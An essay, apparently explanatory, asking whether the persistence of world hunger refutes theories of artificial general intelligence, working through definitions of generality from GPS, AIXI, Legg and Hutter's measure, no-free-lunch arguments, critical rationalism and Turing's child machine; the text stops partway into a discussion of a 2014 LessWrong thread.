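# Should a general problem solver be expected to solve world hunger? Fair tests of theories of artificial general intelligence

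## The objection and its premises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine whose intelligence extends beyond any fixed set of tasks. Unlike a chess program, which can only play chess, an AGI could work on chess, tax law or crop disease without having been built for these in particular. Researchers disagree about how wide its range must be to count as general. Some of them have written theories of what such an intelligence is and how it works, and one objection to those theories can be raised without reading any of them. The argument is roughly that someone who understood general intelligence could build a machine that solves problems in general, and hunger is a more pressing problem than most. Yet people still go hungry, and no machine built on such a theory has changed that, so, the argument goes, either the theories are wrong or the word "general" means nothing in them.

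The objection has a reasonable motivation. A program can win at a board game by methods that work for nothing else, so a theorist who points to a game has shown very little about generality. Hunger is harder to dismiss as a test because the theorist did not pick it, it matters to everyone, and no narrow method seems likely to solve it. The critic thinks that a system called "general" should be able to deal with such a problem.

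Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Its proponents present the theory as an account of a general problem solver, that is, a system that solves problems without anyone having built it for those particular ones.
2. A general problem solver can solve any important problem.
3. World hunger is an important problem.
4. Nothing that anyone has built on the theory has solved world hunger.

Therefore the theory is false or empty.

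Nobody will quarrel with premise 4. Swanson, Curtis and colleagues (2026), in *AI to Fight World Hunger*, a feature from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, put the number of undernourished people at up to 696 million, and the number who cannot afford a healthy diet at 2.7 billion. (They are hopeful about AI all the same.)

The argument is not quite valid. Premises 1 to 3 imply only that the thing the theory describes *can* solve hunger, while premise 4 is about what existing machines *have* done. To make the argument valid, the critic must also assume that somebody has already built the thing the theory describes and that it would have ended hunger by now.

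The critic includes the word "empty" to answer a theorist who denies these assumptions. She might say that no existing machine really embodies her theory. The critic then asks when one would, because if every failure shows only that the real thing has not yet arrived, the theory predicts nothing. Or she might say that a general problem solver might well fail to solve hunger. The critic then asks what else it might fail at, and what "general" was supposed to add. This dilemma is a stronger objection than simply pointing out that people are still hungry, and a good reply has to address it.

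### People who argue this way

A clear published version of premise 2 comes from international development, not AI research. In *The Kozma Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Vota (2024) proposed that the world should judge AGI by whether it can end global poverty. Wayan Vota is a co-founder of ICTworks, a website about technology in development work, and he named the test after a friend, Robert Kozma, who had suggested the idea in a LinkedIn article. Vota writes that we will have true AGI when a system "can devise solutions that significantly reduce or end poverty", something humans have not managed in centuries of trying. Taken alone, that makes success against poverty sufficient for AGI. He ends by making it necessary too, writing that we may declare that AGI has arrived only when AI has solved what we could not. The objection needs this stronger claim, because a system that fails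 a merely sufficient test could still be AGI.

Vota gives two kinds of reason for choosing poverty, and only one concerns intelligence. He thinks Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a human's, suited its time, but that talking, painting and playing chess do not solve the biggest human problems. Poverty is connected to education, health care, political instability and environmental damage, so a system that could deal with it would have to combine social, political and economic knowledge. That is a real argument for using poverty as a test of breadth. But Vota also worries that AGI without ethical goals "risks becoming just another tool for profit or control". He may well be right, but this does not support premise 2, because even a fully general machine could serve nobody except its owner.

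Vota also describes AGI as AI that can understand, learn and apply knowledge "in a generalized way, just like humans", but sets a test that humans have never passed, alone or together. He accepts part of this, because he wants a machine that is "better than us", but a machine could still match a person in generality and fail the Kozma Test.

It is also unclear what would count as passing. *Devising* a solution is less than carrying one out, but it is hard to see how anyone could know that a plan significantly reduces poverty until some government had tried it. Vota adds that solutions must be socially and politically acceptable. In a comment on the post, Nathaniel Calhoun asked what the limits were, and whether the system might override national sovereignty or recommend sanctions or violence against tax havens. Another reader commented that poverty is "a matter of political will not intelligence".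 A third liked the proposal because it set a goal that was ethical, measurable and hard to reach.

Vota does not draw the objection's conclusion. In his view, a machine that fails the test is not an AGI, but its failure implies nothing about whether anyone's theory of AGI is correct.

Pei Wang has spent his career on one theory of AGI. His online introduction to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang 2007, last updated February 2026), sorts the ways in which people understand the "G" in AGI. The most sweeping reading is "Can solve all problems". Wang calls it naive and reports that critics have used it against AGI research, "though no AGI research has proposed such an objective". He and Ben Goertzel had rejected this reading in 2007, writing instead of a potential that depends on "proper experience". Wang is a party to the dispute, but if he is right, premise 2 attributes to theorists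 a claim that they never made.

### Where premise 2 gets its appeal

Other people have loudly made very similar claims. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, describe one camp in the public debate as expecting AI to bring near-utopia, "ending hunger, suffering, and scarcity". The heads of AI companies have tended to talk about poverty more than hunger, but someone told that poverty will end may reasonably assume that hunger will too.

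Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, made the boldest statement when he told an investment forum in Washington on 19 November 2025 that "AI and humanoid robots will actually eliminate poverty". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was on the same stage and said only that everybody's jobs will be different, as Boak (2025) noted in *'Yes, it is an ambitious, crazy thing'*. Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades* reported that Musk expected nobody to need to work in the long term, which he put at "maybe it's 10, 20 years". He made a similar prediction at the White House in September 2026, saying that AI and robots would most likely bring an age of abundance and a "universal high income", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*.

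Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more guarded at a summit in Delhi in February 2026. Business Today (2026) quoted him as saying that AI systems could "lift billions out of poverty". The longer extract in The Free Press Journal's *'Energy & Ambition Across India Are Incredible'* shows that he was describing a potential, and that he immediately turned to misuse, the autonomous behaviour of models and economic displacement. He had also hedged in *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), which listed economic development and poverty among five areas that powerful AI might transform. There he called himself "an informed amateur" in development economics and warned that everything he was saying "could very easily be wrong".

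Sam Altman of OpenAI has come closest to premise 2 in its full generality. Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that, given plentiful intelligence and energy, "we can theoretically have anything else", which would include food. But Altman added a condition in parentheses, "(and good governance)", and a reader who thinks that hunger persists because of bad governance will see meeting that condition as most of the problem.

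A critic can quote Musk, the head of an AI company, as asserting more or less what the objection requires, but Amodei's and Altman's claims are weaker. None of these promises is due yet. Musk's ten or twenty years end in 2035 at the earliest, and Altman expected intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s. Amodei was writing about the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, and he thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

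A claim that AGI already exists gives the critic better support. In March 2026 Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved, a remark that Kahn (2026) examined in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* If Huang is right, AGI and mass hunger coexist today, and "wait and see" is no longer an answer. But no one can agree on what the term means, according to the rest of Kahn's headline. Wang concludes from this disagreement that such announcements are "only personal opinions".

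Some critics object to the vagueness itself. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) call AGI "a vague signifier" for a technology that will "somehow lead to endless abundance", and they think the vagueness suits people who are raising capital. They open with Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, who promised in January 2025 that superintelligence would solve issues mankind "would never ever have thought that we could solve". They also quote OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and argue that companies choose definitions to fit their own economic arrangements. This criticism is related to the charge that AGI theory is empty, but it is aimed at the word and how promoters use it. Someone could accept all of it and still think a particular theory of general intelligence was precise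 and even true.

### A theory, a machine and a promise

According to Wang, an AGI project typically consists of a theory of intelligence in ordinary human language, a model that expresses the theory in symbols or mathematics, and an implementation of the model in software or hardware.

AIXI, a mathematical account of an ideally intelligent agent, shows that a theory can be useless in practice without being empty. It treats intelligence as the pursuit of goals or, more technically, the maximisation of some measure of utility. The model combines sequential decision theory, which specifies what an agent should do when it knows the probabilities that govern its surroundings, with Solomonoff's theory of induction, which supplies predictions when it doesn't. No program could implement AIXI exactly, because the model is uncomputable, although there is a reduced version, AIXItl, with limits on running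 time and program length. Nobody has ended hunger with AIXI because nobody can build it, so Premise 4 is true of it, but only trivially. A critic might fairly call such a theory useless, and Wang records the complaint that it is unrealistic, but it isn't empty, since its content is fully formal. If AIXI is mistaken about what intelligence is, we wouldn't find that out from hunger figures.

The programs do exist for ACT-R, a theory of human cognition. Researchers write a separate one for each task, such as solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, remembering a list of words or controlling aircraft. Each program adds assumptions about its task to the general theory, and the researchers compare its results with those of people doing the same task. People have not ended world hunger, so an ACT-R program that did would, if anything, match the human data poorly.

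The objection conflates a theory, a machine and a promise, which fail in different ways. A theory of intelligence is false if it describes intelligence incorrectly. A machine fails if it cannot do what its builders say it can. A promise fails if the promised result does not come about, even if the cause is a war or a budget cut unrelated to AI. Engineers may build a very capable machine on a mistaken theory, or on no particular theory. It may take decades to build a computer that can run even an approximation of a sound theory. And governments might end hunger with the help of quite narrow software, in which case the promoters would have been right about the outcome, but we would have learned nothing about general intelligence.

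The promises also come from particular people. Altman's company makes ChatGPT, which Wang counts among AGI projects, so a critic can reasonably ask how Altman's promises apply to it, but it would be odd to judge AIXI by what Musk told investors.

Premise 1 concerns a theory. Premise 2 concerns a machine, and is appealing largely because of the promises. Premise 4 concerns the machines that people have actually built, but the conclusion is about the theory. The critic can reply that a theory of intelligence should eventually show up in working machines, and that promoters rely on the science's reputation when they make their promises. Both points are fair, but the critic still has to explain how a failure of the machines or the promises counts against the theory, and the four premises don't do that.

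Whether premise 2 is true depends on what "general" covers, and on how much a general intelligence must be able to do when first switched on, before it has learned anything for itself. Premise 3 assumes that hunger is something a problem solver could solve, so we need to ask what kind of problem hunger is. We also need to ask whether more intelligence would end it, which matters for both premises 2 and 3. Whether the conclusion follows from premise 4 depends on what a failure would show about a theory, and on whether the failure counts for more if success was promised. Premise 1 is about what the theory's proponents have claimed, which we need to know before we can say which tests of the theory would be fair.

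## What "general" means

Premise 2 is that a general problem solver can solve any important problem. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver, or GPS, in 1957, and Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* followed at the end of 1958. These three would be the most likely people to hold premise 2.

### The General Problem Solver

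In his textbook chapter *GPS*, Peter Norvig describes the aim as "a single computer program that could solve any problem, given a suitable description". He quotes Simon making a similarly ambitious claim, that there were now in the world "machines that think, that learn and create".

GPS depended heavily on a suitable description of the problem. According to a University of Texas lecture note, *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, the program needed a set of states, a set of operators (actions that turn one state into another), a start and a goal. It also needed a way to find the differences between two states, and a table showing which operators were likely to reduce which differences. Much of this was knowledge about the particular problem, and a person had to supply it. GPS itself contributed means–ends analysis, a method that compares the current state with the goal and picks an operator that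 should reduce the most important difference. If an obstacle prevents it from applying that operator, it makes removing the obstacle a new goal and works on that in the same way.

The Tower of Hanoi is a good illustration. There are three pegs, A, B and C. A small, a medium and a large disk sit on A, with the largest at the bottom, and the goal is to get all three onto C. You may move only one disk at a time and may never put a disk on top of a smaller one. Suppose that somebody has told GPS to treat larger disks as more important. It can then proceed as follows:

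1. All three disks are on the wrong peg. The large one matters most, so GPS picks the operator "move the large disk to C". The other two are on top of it, so GPS adopts the subgoal of getting them onto B.
2. The medium disk matters more than the small one, so GPS tries to move it to B. The small disk is in the way, so moving that to C becomes a further subgoal.
3. Nothing prevents this. GPS moves the small disk to C, the medium disk to B, and then the small disk onto the medium one.
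4. The large disk is now free, and GPS moves it to C.
5. The medium disk is the largest one still out of place, and the small disk is on top of it again. GPS moves the small disk to A, the medium disk to C, and finally the small disk to C.

That makes seven moves, the fewest possible. The program chooses moves that bring it closer to the goal, like someone climbing a hill in the dark by always stepping upwards. But each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and in more realistic problems the number of possible paths grew too quickly for the program to search them effectively.

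Ernst and Newell (1967) devoted a conference paper, *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*, to the difficulty of describing problems to GPS. In their 1969 book, *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving*, they tried the program on eleven tasks. Some were puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi, getting people across a river, measuring water with jugs, turning over coins, and helping a monkey reach bananas. Others came from mathematics, logic and language, such as integrating a formula, proving a theorem, parsing a sentence, and continuing a series of letters. One task was to cross all the bridges of Königsberg exactly once, which Euler had shown to be impossible.

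This list is varied for one program, so it is fair to call the program general compared with a chess program. But for every problem on it, someone could write down the starting state, the permitted moves and the goal. Nobody has done that for world hunger, and whether anybody could depends on what kind of problem hunger is.

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that the program's name promised too much. He objected that AI researchers habitually named programs after what they hoped the programs would do, and he would have preferred a name that described how GPS searches. Paine (2009), in a column about the paper also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, notes that McDermott ridiculed three such mistakes and admitted making them himself.

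McDermott objects to a label, and you can agree with him and still think that means–ends analysis is a good account of how people solve puzzles. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, thought it captured the general structure of human cognition, but he had to add the notion of strength to explain why people get better with practice. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, also see the lack of learning as the main gap. They write that the puzzles GPS solved "are not really general problems" because solving them involved no learning, although they think a mind probably needs something like GPS's basic algorithm for planning.

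Despite its ambitious name, the General Problem Solver (GPS) could work on a problem only if someone described it suitably. Its failure to end world hunger therefore doesn't contradict what Newell, Shaw and Simon claimed for it.

### Wang's four readings

On the reading that Wang calls naive, an AGI can solve all problems, including world hunger. It would also have to solve the halting problem, which is to write a program that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program exists. A theory that described a solver of all problems would therefore be false, and the critic could reject it without bringing up hunger.

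At least one prominent advocate of AGI had rejected the naive reading of "general" years before the field had its own conferences. In a mailing-list exchange about the limits of intelligence, Goertzel (2002) argued that any finite system can solve "a zero percentage" of the problems that one could formulate mathematically. If the system also has much less capacity than the universe, he thought, it can solve only a very small share of the problems within the universe. Learning can enlarge that share, but as he put it, "You can't solve a twenty-pound problem with a ten-pound AGI program." These limits don't excuse any particular failure, since a tiny share of all possible problems might well include hunger.

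A more popular reading is that an AGI can solve all the problems that humans can solve. Wang thinks that many current debates about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, come from this reading, and reports the criticism that it is too human-centred. Whether it includes world hunger depends on whether "humans" means individuals or groups. No single person can end world hunger, however clever. Governments, farmers and aid agencies together perhaps could, but they haven't yet, and people disagree about why.

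Published definitions of AGI tend to compare machines with individual people. Goldfeder and colleagues collected several, including one from Dan Hendrycks and co-authors under which an AGI must match the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". A well-educated adult cannot end hunger, so a machine could meet that definition without being able to end it either. The standard in the OpenAI charter is better-than-human performance at *most* economically valuable work, which allows an exception as large as ending hunger. A critic who wants to judge generality by human ability and still expect an AGI to end hunger has to compare the machine with humanity as a whole, and then show that humanity as a whole can end hunger.

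AIXI, the ideal agent that no program can implement exactly, fits a third reading, "Can solve all computable problems". A problem is computable, roughly, if some program would give the right answer to every instance of it in a finite time. World hunger is not computable in this sense because it has no input or correct output, and producing a plan doesn't feed anybody. Some of the questions an aid agency faces are computable, such as how to supply a set of towns most cheaply given the stocks in the warehouses, the state of the roads and the number of trucks. The computable reading therefore includes many calculations that would be useful against hunger, but not the problem of hunger itself.

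A system that "can solve" a problem may also take an extremely long time to do so, which matters for hunger because time is a large part of that problem. Goertzel sketched a simple system that behaves somewhat like AIXItl, the reduced version of AIXI. It records everything it has sensed and its own internal states. It then searches every program up to a certain length for the one that, judging by this record, has the highest expected score on whatever the system is trying to maximise, and runs that program. There are more than 10^30 strings of just 100 bits, and a useful program would be far longer. Goertzel concluded that if you define intelligence as maximising some quantity, the problem of building AGI is basically one of saving space and time.

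Wang's own system, NARS, illustrates the remaining reading, "Can *try* to solve all representable problems". Hunger is in scope here, because we can represent the problem to a machine in an ordinary sentence. But a machine that read a report about famine, thought for an hour and gave up would also have tried. If a theorist meant only this by "general", the critic's charge of emptiness would be hard to answer. Wang himself notes that people have criticised the reading as vague, which is a milder version of that charge.

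The statement that he and Goertzel made in 2007 has more content. They credited an AGI only with a potential to solve "any problem in any domain, given proper experience". That includes world hunger, and it is about as close as the AGI literature gets to premise 2. Taken literally, the statement is too strong, since no amount of experience will help with the halting problem. The word "proper" is a more important difficulty. If experience counts as proper only when it leads to success, every failure can be blamed on the wrong experience, and the critic is right that the claim predicts nothing. To avoid this, the theorist has to describe the experience in advance. She might say, for instance, that a machine that had studied fifty past famines should plan relief for the next one better than a machine that had studied five. That could turn out to be false. It is also a much weaker claim than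 that the machine will end hunger everywhere, which nobody has any experience of doing.

### No free lunch

Some people believe that mathematics rules out general intelligence. They cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made well known in the 1990s. Roughly, every method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so a method that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others.

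For example, suppose that every harvest is either good (G) or bad (B), and that a forecaster sees two years and has to predict the third. There are eight possible three-year histories: GGG, GGB, GBG, GBB, BGG, BGB, BBG and BBB. Any rule gives her one prediction for each pair of years she might see. The third harvest could go either way after each pair, so her prediction is right in one of the two histories and wrong in the other. Every rule is therefore right in exactly four of the eight histories. Across all eight, predicting the same as last year does no better than predicting the opposite or tossing a coin.

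Now suppose that harvests come in runs and never change twice within three years, which eliminates GBG and BGB. "Same as last year" is now right in four of the remaining six histories, and "opposite of last year" in only two. The forecaster's rule does better because it suits the world she lives in, not because she has become cleverer.

The standard reply to the argument from these theorems generalises this point. According to AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI safety to newcomers, AGI has to perform well only in our universe, which is far from random. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) explains more exactly that the theorems apply if we treat every possible output of a problem as equally likely, or nearly so in a technical sense. If we instead think of problems as programs, we cannot treat them all as equally likely, because there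 are infinitely many. We have to give some more weight than others, and the usual choice, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, favours shorter programs. With such a weighting, some agents can be better than others in general.

We think this reply succeeds against the claim that general intelligence is impossible. But it also means that a theorist cannot cite the no-free-lunch theorems to explain her machine's failure to deal with hunger, because hunger is a problem in our structured world.

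Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorems for a different purpose, to argue for specialists. They say that if a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets next to nothing, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat it at those. This is plausible, but it assumes that effort spent on one task is lost to the others, and often it isn't. Someone who learns statistics to study crop yields can also use it to study child mortality. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, but reply that it can also hurt when they compete for the same resources. How much a general system loses to a specialist therefore depends on the tasks, and we can't tell from the theorems which case we are in.

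*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, dismisses the theorems as "uninteresting" because nobody needs a machine that does well in *all* environments. But it considers whether something similar might be true of the environments we do care about. In its toy model, a machine has separate scores for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and its power is their product. Suppose that machines with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) are equally hard to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most lopsided machine is the most powerful, even though multiplying the scores favours all-round ability. The numbers are invented, and the post still maintains that general intelligence is possible. One commenter objected that evolution produced a general intelligence that could specialise in chemical engineering or programming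 long before it produced any animal with an instinct for chemical engineering.

The model raises a problem for premise 2. The machine that did most to reduce hunger might have modest general ability and a huge advantage in something specific, such as plant breeding or persuading governments. We would learn little about general intelligence from its success, and a more general machine might do worse.

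### A measure of generality

Giving more weight to simpler problems also makes it possible to put a number on general intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, proposed the best-known measure in 2007. In words, intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In symbols:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summing over every environment μ in E

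- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score for universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment, something that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces μ on some fixed reference computer.

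The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of environment μ. An environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. With the usual way of encoding programs, the weights add up to at most 1.

World hunger fits this scheme better than it fits the idea of a computable problem. The agent can act and observe the results, and the reward could be the share of people who get enough to eat. But complete failure would hardly affect the agent's score. Suppose the shortest program for this environment were only 100 bits long, which is barely enough to store the words "world hunger". The environment's weight would then be 2^(−100), and an agent that earned no reward there would lose less than 10^(−30) of a point. Any realistic model of the world's food supply would need a much longer program, so the loss would be even smaller.

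An agent could also fail in every environment above some level of complexity and still score very close to the maximum. Because the weights have a finite total, we can always find a level above which the remaining weights add up to as little as we like.

A real agent that did nearly perfectly in so many simple environments would have to be a superb learner, and it would quite likely be good at some complicated things too. But that is a further claim about how abilities go together, and the definition does not contain it. The weights can also change, because K depends on the choice of reference computer. If we chose a strange one with a model of the world's food supply built in as a single short instruction, hunger would count for a lot. Legg and Hutter's formula gives no reason to make that choice, so the critic would have to argue for it on other grounds, presumably moral ones.

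Goldfeder and colleagues object that the measure is not feasible as a definition of AGI, because no finite machine can be strong in every computable environment. This seems too quick, since Legg and Hutter offer a scale, and a machine can sit in the middle of a scale without being strong everywhere. It is harder to see how anyone would measure a machine's position, because K is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter themselves conceded that they would have to overcome practical problems to turn the measure into a usable test.

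A total also doesn't show how evenly an agent's successes are distributed. Hernández-Orallo therefore separates generality from ability, defining a general agent as one with similar success over a wide range of tasks, whether that success is usually good or usually bad. By this definition, an agent that is very bad at everything is completely general, though he says the interesting agents are those that are reasonably good at everything and not necessarily perfect at anything. A machine that could do everything except end hunger would be slightly less than fully general, but far more general than one that could only end hunger.

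We don't yet know how safely one can infer a capable machine's ability in one field, such as reducing hunger, from its ability in another. For people, such inferences have some basis. Charles Spearman found over a century ago that those who do well on one mental test usually do well on others. But the average correlation between tests was 0.78 in his less able group and only 0.47 in the group with normal abilities, which suggests that ability in one area is a poorer guide to ability in another as people get more able. Later researchers disputed this finding. Hernández-Orallo looked for the same pattern in programs entered in a 2015 video-game competition and in very simple artificial agents acting in abstract worlds. He didn't find it, nor did he find clear evidence that correlations grow stronger with ability. However, these agents were a long way from being able to plan food supplies.

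### All or nothing?

Some philosophers would say that degrees and averages are the wrong way to think about generality. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 LessWrong post, presents a view that draws on Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch. On this view, people create knowledge by guessing and then looking for errors in their guesses. They can apply this method to any problem, so they are "universal knowledge creators", able to create any knowledge that can be created. Nothing is partly universal, and a dog, according to the post, creates no knowledge at all, because evolution has already put everything it needs into its genes, apart from some fine-tuning.

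The main argument for this is an analogy with computers. Washing machines contain general-purpose chips because making a universal computer and programming it is easier than making a partly universal one. Likewise, according to the post, something that could create knowledge about only some subjects would be harder to build than something without that restriction. On this view, AI will arrive in a single jump, and because people are already universal, no AI can ever have a greater potential for creating knowledge than we have.

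If this is right, premise 2 is doubtful, because there are already about eight billion general problem solvers and people still go hungry. A critical rationalist would say that people can find out how to end hunger, if such knowledge is possible, but that they haven't found it yet or haven't acted on it. An AGI would be in the same position, so its failure to end hunger would count against its universality no more than our failure counts against ours.

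The critics on LessWrong thought this misused the word "can". The post's defenders pointed out that our ancestors on the savannah had no idea how to build a nuclear reactor but had the potential to, and asked why we should not expect to build anything else possible, given time. One commenter replied that counting ourselves among the things that can build anything is like counting yourself among "people who've been on the moon" because you would like to be an astronaut. He added that by similar reasoning he was an office block, since he could in theory build machines that would build machines that would build one.

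The joke has a point, because in ordinary speech "can" covers both what you could do now and what you could learn to do. Premise 2 is plausible in the first sense, since we would need to explain why a machine that could end hunger *now* had not done so. The critical rationalists defend universality only in the second sense, over an unlimited future. The objection needs a claim like "it would have done so by now", which does not follow from "it could eventually learn to".

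The claim that nothing is partly universal looks weaker. Commenters pointed to orcas that strand themselves on beaches to catch seal pups. Only two groups are known to do this, and there is evidence that adults teach the technique to their young, so the knowledge does not seem to come from genes. One of the post's defenders guessed that genes explained it anyway. Another commenter complained that the theory was now unfalsifiable, because its supporters could attribute anything an animal worked out to built-in flexibility. This is another form of the charge that the theory is empty, and here it seems fair to us.

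A similar difficulty arises with machines. According to the post, AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, creates no knowledge, and one of its defenders listed chemistry, website design, poetry and knitting among the fields in which a real knowledge creator would have to show results. The post's supporters said they would gladly call a system universal if it could create knowledge in several unrelated fields. Language models now do competent work in many of these fields. Critical rationalists can either accept that the jump has happened or argue that the knowledge came from the training data, but the second answer sounds rather like what they said about the orcas.

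*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, a 2025 blog post, criticizes Deutsch's view of people. It attributes to him the claim that everyone is a "universal explainer" who could in principle grasp any idea that a computer could represent, so people differ in knowledge but not in intelligence. The post objects that this is like saying all computers are equally capable because they could all run the same programs with enough memory and time. Real computers and real people have limited memory. According to the post, Deutsch answers that we could add to our memory and processing power. The post replies that this changes the subject, since someone with a radically enlarged mind would have a different kind of intelligence.

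AI researchers had much the same argument in December 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that Yann LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. They hold that the human brain is extremely general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In their paper, Goldfeder and co-authors, including LeCun, answer that with finite time, memory and attention we can deal with only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". They think we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player in history, who loses to any decent chess program. In their view, humans are bad at chess, and Carlsen is good only compared with other humans.

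Both sides could accept all the facts about brains and chess and still disagree about whether to ignore limits of time and memory when we call something general. Ignoring them may be reasonable for a question in pure mathematics, but it isn't for hunger, because a solution that takes ten thousand years is useless to the critic and to anyone who is hungry.

The remaining position is that generality comes in degrees. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, defends this view by comparing machines and humans. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, could not play checkers. The methods behind AlphaGo were more general because they also worked for chess and Atari video games, but they could not have fetched milk from a shop. Humans are more general still, though not universal.

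The page connects degrees of generality with kinds of learning. In its example, Alice memorises the route from her house to each place she needs to visit, while Beth studies a map of the town. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can get to places she has never been and use what she knows to plan streets for another town. The page recommends judging how general something is by how much it learns rather than how much it knows. It also acknowledges that nobody yet has a mature formal theory of generality or an agreed way to measure the range of challenges a mind can cope with.

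This seems to us the most sensible of the three positions, partly because it doesn't require us to say that dogs know nothing or that people can do everything. It counts against premise 2, because if generality comes in degrees, calling a system general implies only that it can handle a wide range of problems, which need not include world hunger. The critic can ask how wide the range is, and the theorist should answer, but her answer may leave hunger out.

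### "Anything important"

Goldfeder and colleagues would rather give up the word. They sort definitions of AGI by whether the machine must be able to *do* the tasks straight away or to *learn* them, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything that humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Premise 2 refers to any important problem, so it belongs under "anything important".

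They propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. They define it as intelligence "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" that can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human domain. Their abstract is a little narrower and mentions only the *important* things that humans can do. They expect such a system to rely on specialised parts, and don't think the same AI should predict protein structures and do the laundry.

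SAI is meant to be a more modest goal than AGI, and in one way it is, but it demands more in the case of hunger. A machine that has to match a well-educated adult need not be able to end hunger, because no adult can. SAI has to go beyond the human domain wherever there is something useful to do, and few tasks seem more useful than feeding hundreds of millions of people. The paper describes SAI as covering whatever "is important both inside and outside the human realm". It doesn't define "utility", so supporters of SAI could try to exclude hunger, but that would be difficult on any ordinary understanding of the word.

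Premise 2 therefore has some support in the recent literature, from researchers who reject the term "general". They support a version about learning. They measure SAI by how quickly a system acquires new skills, and a machine that knew nothing about food when first switched on could still do very well by that measure.

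## What a general intelligence must be able to do at the start

A theorist who defines general intelligence in terms of learning can reply to the critic that an AGI need not be good at anything when first switched on, as long as it can become good. A newborn baby cannot grow wheat or run a ministry of agriculture, but nobody concludes that babies lack general intelligence. Similarly, if a machine built on her theory has not ended hunger, it may not have learned how yet.

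This reply is reasonable but convenient, because someone selling a machine that will never learn anything could say the same. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know what the machine can do at the start and what claims about its learning the theorist has committed to.

### Turing's child machine

The reply goes back to Turing (1950), which proposed a conversational test for machines. Turing estimated that sixty people working at his own rate, about a thousand digits of program a day, might write a program that could pass in fifty years if they never had to throw anything away. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educating it.

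Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If so, programmers would need to write only the mechanism, and teachers could supply the rest. According to Proudfoot (2017), Turing thought that a child, whether human or machine, becomes intelligent only through education. A child machine would therefore not be intelligent on its first day, and we could conclude nothing from its ignorance of farming.

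Turing described the machine's education in enough detail that his proposal could fail. He assumed, as a first approximation, that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. He didn't expect the first child machine to be a good one, so he recommended teaching one, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another and comparing the two. He had taught one machine a few things himself, but admitted that his methods were too unorthodox for the attempt to count as a real success. He thought the time to run his conversational test would be the end of the twentieth century, and said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 binary digits of storage to do well in it.

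Turing was less sure how much to build into the child machine at the start. It could be as simple as possible, or it could include a complete system of logical inference. Rewards and punishments alone would not be enough to teach it, because they carry so little information. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would take a great many blows to learn it. The machine would therefore also need another way to receive instructions from a teacher.

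Later supporters of the reply have said more definitely what a system needs at the start. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) wrote that the mark of a generally intelligent system is its ability to acquire and improve knowledge and skills, not how much it has of either. But his system still needs senses, a coherent way to store what it learns, some means of acting on the world, and control over which data it attends to, since the world offers far more detail than any machine can process. Voss uses the term "seed AI" for a system that begins with a small, carefully chosen set of abilities like these and builds on them. So a theorist who says that an AGI need not be good at anything should mean that it need not be good at any particular subject, though it must be good at learning.

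### FizzBuzz

In 2014 two people argued about this in the comments on a LessWrong post, *Will AGI surprise the world?* One was privately designing an AGI. He thought AGI was one to two decades away, or two to five years if a well-funded project started at once. He said part of his design produced programs that wrote other programs faster, better and more cheaply than people could.

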